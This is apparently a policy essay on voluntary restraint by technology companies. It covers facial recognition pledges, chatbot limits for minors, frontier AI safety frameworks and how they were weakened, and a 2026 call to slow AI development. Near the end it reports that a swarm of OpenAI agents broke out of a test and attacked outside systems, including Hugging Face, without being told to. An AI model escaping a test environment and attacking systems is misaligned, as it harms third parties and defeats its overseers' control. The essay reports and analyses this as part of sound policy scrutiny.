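A weakness of such conditions is that the company decides when they have been met. Smith asked for a national law, but Microsoft's current documentation for developers describes the 2020 promise as lasting "until strong regulation, grounded in human rights, has been enacted". Read literally, that could include a strict state law, and a handful of states had passed one by 2021. Microsoft has not ended the promise on that basis. It also helped that competitors could neither bring about the condition nor remove it, whereas AI companies later made some of their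 safety pledges depend on what their rivals did.

### Who supplies the police now

Most police departments that used facial recognition in June 2020 did not have to change supplier. They bought mainly from specialists, such as NEC of Japan, Idemia of France and Clearview AI, an American start-up that had copied billions of photographs from websites and social networks. None of these companies adopted a pledge like Amazon's. Smith had warned of this and used it to argue for a law, saying that responsible companies should not "cede this market to those that are not prepared to take a stand".

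Displacement was probably small, because IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had few police customers to lose. The pledges may still have prevented some use. Thousands of police departments are too small to negotiate with a specialist vendor but could have bought a $7-a-month service from a company whose cloud they perhaps already used. Nobody has measured how many would have done so. The specialist vendors kept selling. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, September 2026) reports that the Bureau of Indian Affairs had Clearview running months before it published a notice seeking six accounts to search for missing persons.

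The largest growth has been in the federal government. Since May 2025 immigration agents have used a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to photograph people's faces and fingerprints on the street. The app sends the images to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose systems compare them with passport, visa and criminal records and return possible names. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reported in January 2026 that NEC supplies the matching technology. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has no contract with NEC and gets the service through CBP, according to the federal inventory entry reproduced by DHS AI Explorer. The databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

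The app is one of many such systems. MeriTalk counted 30 uses of facial recognition in the Department of Homeland Security's inventory. The FBI has started five projects that generate leads partly from suggested facial matches, and four were in operation by February 2026. Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up* reports that the bureau seldom names the vendors behind its most sensitive systems. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a company that made a promise in 2020 is one of those vendors.

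Local police may soon be able to scan faces without buying software. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) describes an internal document, obtained by 404 Media, in which ICE planned to give a version of its facial recognition app to potentially more than a thousand local agencies. An officer would scan a face, and the app would search more than 250 million government records. It would then either tell the officer not to detain the person on ICE's behalf or supply a reference code for getting more information from ICE. Amazon's and Microsoft's terms restrict how police use their own software, so they don't apply to an app that a federal agency supplies and that relies on another company's technology.

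## Chatbots and minors, 2025

In autumn 2025, OpenAI and Character.AI limited how users under 18 could talk to their chatbots. Meta had announced its own limits in late August. The three companies acted after teenagers had died and a journalist had obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. Character.AI went furthest by closing its main feature to minors, perhaps two million people. OpenAI and Character.AI earned most of their money from people talking to chatbots, whereas the police customers that Amazon gave up in 2020 had paid it very little.

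### The first lawsuit and the wait for others to follow

Character.AI lets people talk with chatbots that play a celebrity, a cartoon figure, a friend or a therapist. Users create most of them. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational AI that Google declined to release. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against the company quotes Shazeer as saying in 2023 that big firms worry about "launching products that can say anything" and that a start-up could move faster. Google's caution did not keep this kind of product off the market, because the two engineers left to build one.

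In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after long and intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. The company announced new safety measures as the case became public. That December, after a second lawsuit, it introduced a more cautious model for teenagers, but no large competitor took similar steps.

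Rivals could still hope that the courts would protect them, because it was unclear whether the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts also covered text generated by a company's own software. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. Stan (2026) reported in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that by June 2026 courts had rejected the shield for chatbots.

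### Three companies act

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta document allowed the company's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children (reprinted in Dawn as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, 2025). Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. On 25 August attorneys general from 44 American jurisdictions wrote to a dozen AI companies demanding better protection for children, according to PPC Land. The next day the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts.

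| Company | Announced in 2025 | Limit for under-18s | How it judged age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 29 August | Chatbots no longer discuss self-harm, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, who also lose some characters | Birth date given at sign-up, and software that looks for teenagers posing as adults |
| OpenAI | 2 September, available from 29 September | Parents can link their account to a teenager's, which brings stricter content rules, optional quiet hours and alerts about possible self-harm | The family's own declaration; from January 2026, also software that estimates age |
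| Character.AI | 29 October, complete by 25 November | No open-ended chat, with a limit of two hours a day until then | Declared birth date, software that estimates age, and outside identity checks |

An open-ended chat is a conversation with no set length or direction. Character.AI still let teenagers make videos, stories and streams with its characters, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats* explains that the company's software for determining users' ages relied partly on which characters they chose to talk to. The company combined this software with tools from outside firms such as Persona.

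Character.AI is the only one of the three with useful figures on how many people its limit affected. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said it had about 20 million monthly users, under 10 per cent of whom reported being minors, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. Company records cited in a later court filing show a similar share. Americans had opened 21.6 million accounts by March 2025, 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The true share was probably higher, because the company had not checked ages at sign-up until recently.

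These teenagers also used the service heavily. Sherwood News reported that Character.AI's younger users made 26 visits a month of about 18 minutes each, or nearly eight hours in total, while ChatGPT users made 13 visits of about 6 minutes, or a little over one hour. Character.AI did not publish its revenue from minors. Anand told reporters that ending their chats "wasn't a very hard decision", which suggests that they brought in much less money than their hours of use would imply.

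No one lost access to ChatGPT because of OpenAI's controls, which at first affected only families that chose to link accounts. After Meta's August changes, teenagers could still use its general assistant and most of its characters. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to all its characters until it had a new version with parental controls. Neither company said how many minors its changes affected.

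Several companies changed little. xAI had introduced Ani, a flirtatious animated companion, in July 2025 and announced no comparable limit for minors that autumn. Google and Snap both offered chatbots to teenagers and kept largely to the protections they already had. The attorneys general had also written to the makers of Chai, Nomi and Replika, smaller apps built around companionship, but none of them set off any wider movement. (Anthropic had less to change, since its terms already required users to be adults.)

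Teenagers who lost their characters had many alternatives and could easily switch. Anand said that Character.AI's earlier limits had already sent some minors to less safe platforms, though nobody has measured how many. The claim was also a defence of the company's earlier slowness, but it is plausible, since a survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media, cited by Senator Markey's office, found that 72 per cent of American teenagers had tried an AI companion.

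### Separating the pressures

Press reporting has the clearest independent effect. Meta removed the passages about children when Reuters asked about them, before the story was published and officials could react. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the day after publication and complained in a letter that Meta had acted "only after this alarming content came to light" (Senator Hawley's office, 2025). By the time Meta announced broader changes, 15 days after the report, it had also received the attorneys general's letter and the Raines had sued OpenAI, so any of these events could have prompted the changes.

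Of the possible triggers, the Raine lawsuit came closest in time to OpenAI's first response. On the day the suit became public, the company promised parental controls in a post and conceded that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A week later it said the controls would arrive within a month. OpenAI could not have been copying Meta, which had not yet announced its changes when OpenAI made its first promise. The attorneys general's letter had arrived only a day earlier and focused mainly on Meta. Press coverage is harder to rule out, because newspapers reported the parents' allegations as soon as they sued.

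The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry is close to a test of what an official inquiry does by itself. On 11 September the agency ordered seven companies to explain how they assessed their chatbots' safety and limited the effects on children, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025). Such orders compel a company to answer questions but not to change its product. Two went to Meta and its subsidiary Instagram and one to OpenAI, and these companies had already acted. The other four went to Google's parent company, Snap, xAI and Character.AI. Of these, only Character.AI announced a major new restriction that autumn, 48 days after the order. The others may have made smaller changes without announcing them, but the demand for information did not lead to widespread bans.

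A public hearing seems to have had a quicker effect. On 16 September Adam Raine's father and Garcia testified to a Senate subcommittee. Hours earlier, OpenAI announced that it was building software to estimate users' ages and would apply its rules for teenagers when a user's age was uncertain. The plan must have existed earlier, so the hearing probably affected the date of the announcement more than its content.

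On 13 October California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them that they are talking to a machine, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. A company that never checks ages therefore has fewer duties towards minors. People harmed by a violation can sue.

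Newsom vetoed a stricter bill the same day, saying it might end up banning minors from these products altogether. On 29 October, sixteen days later, Character.AI announced that it would adopt much of that ban itself. State law cannot be the reason, since the veto had just removed the strongest threat in California. But the day before the announcement, Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal had introduced a federal bill to ban AI companions for minors.

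Character.AI had surely begun designing its age-checking system before it announced the ban on teenagers. Garcia had sued a year earlier, and several states had been investigating the company since then. Over that year, it tried filters, a separate model for teenagers and information for parents. By the time of the ban, it faced suits from several families. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company cited questions from regulators. The ban therefore looks like the last in a series of steps under growing pressure, though the Senate bill may have determined the day it was announced.

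Companies also had a commercial reason to sort users by age. On 14 October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults once its age checks were in place. A company that can identify minors can be stricter with them and more permissive with adults, so an age check may hurt its business less than a rule that applies to all users.

### Do the protections work?

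Character.AI's earlier safeguards often failed when adults posing as children tested them. In September 2025, two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, reported 669 harmful exchanges in 50 hours of conversation through accounts registered to children, or about one every four and a half minutes. The groups wanted tighter rules and their testers chose which characters to talk to, so the rate does not represent an average teenager's experience.

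Ending open-ended chat for minors avoids the need to judge each reply, but only if the company knows who is under 18. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that doubts about the age checks appeared as soon as Character.AI announced the ban. Kentucky, which was suing the company, alleged in January 2026 that children could still reach the chats by entering a false birth date, and that Stories, the feature offered to teenagers instead, let them set up romantic and violent scenes between characters. Kentucky's account is not independent, but anyone with a phone could check the birth-date claim.

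The best evidence in Character.AI's favour is a test reported in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026). In October 2026, Oberoi tried and failed to reproduce 2025 conversations described in Kentucky's complaint, in which chatbots allegedly told users to starve or hurt themselves. One reporter's failure to get such answers is consistent with better filters, but it is weak evidence about millions of conversations.

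Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, tested OpenAI's parental controls soon after their launch. He got around them in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account on the same computer. When he held a worrying conversation on a linked account, the alert reached the parent about a day later. In January 2026, OpenAI added software that estimates age from how someone uses an account and applies the teenage rules without a parent having to act. This addresses part of the problem, but a new account has little history to judge from.

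### Lawsuits, bankruptcy and a sale

The restrictions did not stop the lawsuits. Character.AI and Google agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four related ones on confidential terms, according to *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January, six weeks after the ban took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) described the suit as the first chatbot harm case brought by a state. The ban did not address harm that had already occurred, and Kentucky used its gaps as further evidence against the company.

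OpenAI's position was similar. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with more safeguards and parental controls. Florida had sued it in June, and eight more states sued on 14 October, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the eight filed separately but shared lawyers and much of their text. Oregon followed in November, seeking at least $2 billion, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). OpenAI replied to the eight states that many competing products lacked its protections and that it wanted policies covering "the entire AI industry". A firm has an obvious interest in a common rule when it has limited itself and some rivals have not.

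Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It partly blamed its legal costs but told the court that the business would have been unsustainable even without them (Koebler 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). The ban on minors cannot have helped its income, but the company was already losing so much money that its bankruptcy shows little about what such a ban costs.

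Two days after Character.AI's bankruptcy filing, 40 attorneys general warned the court that the company's limits on minors' chats were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). California's law, by then in force for nine months, did not require the limits. The states wanted any buyer to accept restrictions on minors' open-ended chats and to use age checks that relied on more than declared birth dates.

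In November, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale of users' data (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). On 2 December, Character.AI announced that a company backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors had won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. The sale excludes accounts belonging to under-18s (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026), but only those of minors whom Character.AI has identified. The states believe that it classed many other minors as adults, and those minors' accounts and conversations would pass to the buyer. The bankruptcy court planned to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

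## Frontier AI safety promises, 2023 to mid-2026

Character.AI and OpenAI limited teenagers' chats after teenagers died. The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have also made promises about disasters that have not happened, such as a terrorist using a model to make a biological weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta promised to stop work on a model if it came close to certain danger levels. By mid-2026 all four had weakened or dropped that promise.

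### The pause nobody took

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be "verifiable" but did not explain how anyone would check it, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused, according to Fortune (2023).

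More than 30,000 people signed the open letter calling for a pause, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. No leading laboratory paused, and in July 2023 Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. In September Max Tegmark, who had organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies because they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

No accident, death or lawsuit had made GPT-4 embarrassing to sell, so the cost of the scandal in the two-firm example was close to zero. A laboratory that paused alone would have given its rivals six months to catch up or pull ahead. The companies also could not see what the others were training.

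### Commitments at the White House and in Seoul

Governments had more success, with smaller requests. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to:

- test models for dangerous abilities before release, with outside help
- share information about risks with one another and with governments
- protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it
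- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people identify AI-made sound and pictures
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- research the risks to society
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer

Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The seven companies agreed to a joint text on a day the White House chose, so the shared timing is weak evidence that they imitated one another. The agreement may have eased their worries about antitrust law. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, suggest that official approval for sharing safety information could make firms less afraid of cooperating. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety practices.

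The commitments required little of the companies. The first version applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which excluded everything they were already selling. It did not require a company to hold back a model that tested badly, and it set no penalties. Nor did it explain when a company should refuse to publish a model's weights, a question on which Meta and most of the others disagreed. The signatories expected regulation from the start, and said they intended to keep the commitments until rules on the same subjects came into force.

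In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish policies setting out how they would assess severe risks and at what thresholds they would act, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. These policies, called frontier safety frameworks, specify which model capabilities call for which safeguards.

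Anthropic had published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. Imitation probably explains these early followers better than government pressure does, though both companies knew that governments were interested. Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with similar frameworks by early 2026 in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed in Seoul, but neither had published a framework by June 2026.

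### How well the companies kept their word

A year after the White House announcement, Transformer found that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, often weakly. OpenAI ran a scheme that paid outsiders for finding security flaws, but it excluded problems with the models themselves. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether a model could copy itself, although the commitments mention that test. (Meta replied that it tested for related hacking abilities.)

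Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 signatories. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each in the White House's own words, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations. They counted only evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

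The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI had the highest, 83 per cent, and Apple, the last to sign, had the lowest, 13 per cent. Companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on that commitment, and none earned full marks. (In the conference version of the paper, Wang and colleagues give an overall average of 54 per cent in the abstract. Its results section puts weight security at 22.9 per cent, which is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and no company scored above two thirds.)

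The 52 per cent average is probably too high. Fourteen companies earned full marks for labelling AI-made sound and pictures, many of them because they made no models that produce either and so had nothing to label. Without that commitment, the average falls to about 46 per cent.

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company that protects its weights well but doesn't disclose this gets the same score as one that protects them badly, and companies have good reason to keep the details of their security from thieves. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. But the need for secrecy doesn't excuse every zero, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to earn two of the three marks for weight security. Some of the other companies barely developed models, so the commitment barely applied to them.

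A mark can also mislead. Meta earned the mark for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its services prevents it from detecting sexual exploitation there. The scores also cannot show what the promises changed. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged about 43 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the early group's business.

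Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, according to the change log of its safety policy. It judged the risk minimal. The omission matters more than the delay, because a weak test can make a model look safer than it is.

The newest assessment of the frameworks is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 letter. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-minus, OpenAI a C-plus, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C-minus and xAI a D. The other four companies had published no framework and received grades from D-minus to F.

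The reviewers complained that companies seldom express their thresholds as numbers, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell when a model has crossed one. They also found that executives make the final decisions. OpenAI's leaders, for example, can override the company's internal safety advisory group.

The grades depend partly on who assigned them. Several panel members are well-known advocates of stronger action on AI risk, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, whose customers can add their own safety controls. The reviewers relied mainly on public information, as Wang and colleagues did. The reviewers' finding that companies have retreated from earlier promises depends much less on opinion, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

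### Three rewritten promises

| Company and date | Earlier promise | After the change | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 4 February 2025 | Not to pursue AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks accepted norms | The list of excluded uses is gone | Global competition, and the need for democracies to lead in AI |
| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | Safeguards that depend on how dangerous its own model is | It may lower them if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | A rival's release would raise the risk whatever OpenAI did |
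| Anthropic, 24 February 2026 | To pause if its safeguards fell behind its models | It promises to delay only in situations defined by what its competitors are doing | Pausing alone could leave less careful developers in front |

Google's promise was the oldest. In 2018, after an outcry over Project Maven, a contract with the US Defense Department, Google let the contract lapse and published a set of principles, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). Under the heading "Applications we will not pursue", the company ruled out technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury", as quoted by Data Center Dynamics. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reports that the list was still on the company's website on 30 January 2025 but had disappeared five days later.

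Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained the new principles in a blog post. They described a "global competition" for leadership in AI (Fortune, 2025) and argued that companies and governments that share democratic values should build AI that "supports national security" (The Star, *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes*, 2025). The old promise had lasted almost seven years and had never depended on what rivals did.

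Between 2024 and 2026 OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic also reversed bans on military work, and xAI committed to supplying the armed forces "without ideological constraints", according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic kept two limits because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In February 2026 it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. Few other restraints in these years led to such a clear loss.

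OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework ten weeks after Google dropped its list of AI applications it would not pursue. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) states that the company "may adjust" its requirements if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported that critics focused on this provision.

OpenAI argues that its safeguards protect fewer people once a rival sells a model that helps people make weapons, because a would-be attacker whom OpenAI turns away can go to the rival. This effect is called displacement. Section 4.3 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* limits the exception. The company must rigorously confirm that the rival has acted, announce its own change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

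The last condition stops OpenAI from lowering its safeguards below those of its least careful competitor, but lets it lower them almost that far. If every company adopted such a clause, the least careful one would in effect set the standard for all of them. Each could judge its own reduction too small to matter, even if the reductions together did matter. The duty to announce a change is the most useful protection, because it gives outsiders a chance to object.

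In its 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. A footnote allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was close to causing a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened this exception in October 2024, six months before OpenAI published its own clause. Under the new wording, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

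On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the general promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy and added an appendix on competitors. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), contains two promises to delay, both concerning "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. This lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
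- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures, it will delay as needed until its own are at least as good.

Neither promise covers the case people worry about most, a close race in which one competitor is careless. The second does not apply if even one competitor is careless or secretive, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about all of them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, and since April its policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic remains free to pause.

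Anthropic's second promise has the same structure as the two-firm example with a threatened law. It can support a general slowdown once one has begun, but it gives nobody a reason to start one. Microsoft's 2020 limit on police sales depends on a law, not on what rivals do.

Competition was only one of Anthropic's reasons. Anthropic (2026) also wrote that its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the strictest security standards alone. Firstpost reports that Anthropic gave Business Insider a shorter explanation, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Williams and Freund mention another reason: a company that must pause when its model crosses a threshold has an incentive to conclude that the model has not crossed it.

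Anthropic changed the rule before it had been tested. The July 2026 text describes the danger as careful developers falling behind careless ones, and says this situation "has not yet arisen". So the company abandoned a promise that it expected would become too burdensome to keep.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would break. They also valued Anthropic's additions, including a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. One reviewer for the safety index judged that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

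The disagreement is about whether Anthropic would have kept its promise to pause, which nobody can now settle. If it would have, it gave up something valuable, because a pause by a leading company would have been strong evidence to governments that the danger was serious. If not, the promise mostly gave outsiders false comfort. Either way, the change made it easier for rivals to loosen their own frameworks, many of which they had modelled on Anthropic's.

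According to the safety index, Google DeepMind and Meta have also retreated from their promises to pause, and Google DeepMind has "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. The companies changed their policies over many months and gave different reasons, so it is hard to prove that they imitated one another, but each later change was less likely to stand out.

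A company that sets its own safety thresholds can also change what a promise means by redefining them. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Until February 2026, one threshold concerned a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic now applies its main test for automated research when its models could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or when AI probably helps to double the pace of progress. In July it added that the second condition excludes cases where progress stays level only because AI offsets a slowdown elsewhere. Its reason, which is defensible, was that such a trend might continue without accelerating.

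In June 2026, OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, within days of Anthropic doing the same. Neither company offered to go first. According to the safety index, any slowdown would require several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop together on terms that others could verify. Company leaders returned to the idea in September 2026 and called for a slower pace.

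### Restraint before any disaster

Some companies did hold back without a scandal. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons, although no attack had occurred and no newspaper had exposed a failure. The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's replies and block dangerous material. Anthropic also strengthened its protection against theft of the model's weights.

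Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, without knowing whether its models had crossed the threshold. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. A laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they end.

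Rivals followed to some extent. In July 2025, about eight weeks after Anthropic applied its safeguards, OpenAI applied its own biological safeguards when it released ChatGPT Agent, a chatbot that can carry out tasks by itself. Anthropic also says that some other companies have adopted similar classifiers, but it does not name them and has an interest in presenting itself as an example. OpenAI may not have been copying, because its framework already required safeguards before it released a model at that level of capability. Competing models were also improving at a similar rate, so companies with similar thresholds would have to act at about the same time.

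The cost was also low. Anthropic called it reasonable, and few paying customers need detailed help with dangerous pathogens. Legitimate biologists lost some of that help, but Anthropic could exempt users it trusted.

Voluntary restraint is harder with hacking ability, because businesses pay for models that are good at finding software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic described Mythos, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in nearly every major operating system and web browser. It could write working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run. Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public and in June released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards.

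Anthropic's framework can't have required this restraint. Six weeks before it described Mythos, the company had rewritten the policy and removed its references to cyber operations, which it had been assessing but had never made a formal category. Fear of a future scandal is a more likely motive. If criminals had used Mythos to break into banks or hospitals, the public would have known whose model it was, so Anthropic would have suffered much of the damage itself. A company can act on that risk before anything goes wrong if it thinks disaster is likely enough.

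It is unclear whether rivals would have chosen to follow the restraint that one company adopted in April, because the government stepped in within about two months. Within days of Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it, citing national security. The safety index reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model, previewed on 26 June. By then OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, so its limits on Sol are poor evidence of voluntary imitation.

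### Which promises became law

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act all build on the frameworks that companies had voluntarily promised to publish, according to Williams and Freund. Large developers must now explain publicly how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic had hoped its policy would influence legislation, and it counts this among the policy's successes.

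California also requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, so violating it is illegal. But the company still chooses most of the thresholds and safeguards and can revise them, so a cautious legal department has a reason to promise less. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, which would address one of the reviewers' main complaints about the frameworks.

The European code comes closest to the old promise to pause. Companies that sign it commit to go ahead with a model only if they themselves judge its risks acceptable. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, but it must still comply with the AI Act and show by other means that it does.

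The laws cover much less than the companies once promised, and none includes an equivalent of Google's former ban on weapons work. The White House commitments outlasted the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which the Trump administration rescinded, but Congress has not turned them into the national law that the signatories said they were waiting for.

Anthropic and OpenAI now keep their legal duties and their voluntary promises in separate documents. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the requirements of California and the EU, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond those requirements. Either company can therefore weaken a voluntary promise without changing its legal document.

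## The call to slow frontier AI, September to December 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026, within nine hours of one another, leaders of Anthropic, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed slower development of frontier AI. (SpaceXAI is the new name of Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX.) Over the next twelve weeks, Anthropic and OpenAI let in outside evaluators, and OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for 11 days and shelved a model it had planned to release. By the end of that period, the companies had not agreed on a limit to the pace or on how to measure it, and the best available measurements suggest that AI was improving faster than a year earlier.

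### What had built up by September

In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Their companies believed they were close to automating AI research, and the signatories warned that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing the frontier. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and several senior people at Google. The signatories did not ask their own employers to slow down. According to the statement, every company is under intense pressure not to do so alone, which is the same problem the two firms face.

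A swarm of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, broke out of a test and attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The non-profit evaluator METR investigated the incident in August. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but nobody had told the agents to attack those systems.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, 2026).

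In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10 per cent. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, quotes both men but mocks the exchange as marketing.

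By then, with the midterm elections due on 3 November, legislators were begging Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, to keep it in session and do something about AI, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

The trigger is hard to identify. Amodei wrote that two things had convinced him: the attack on Hugging Face, and faster progress since about the summer as AI began to help build its successors. Coxon's resignation was not one of them, though it may explain why the essay came out that weekend. If the Hugging Face incident was the trigger, the industry took weeks to react, and OpenAI, where it happened, reacted first.

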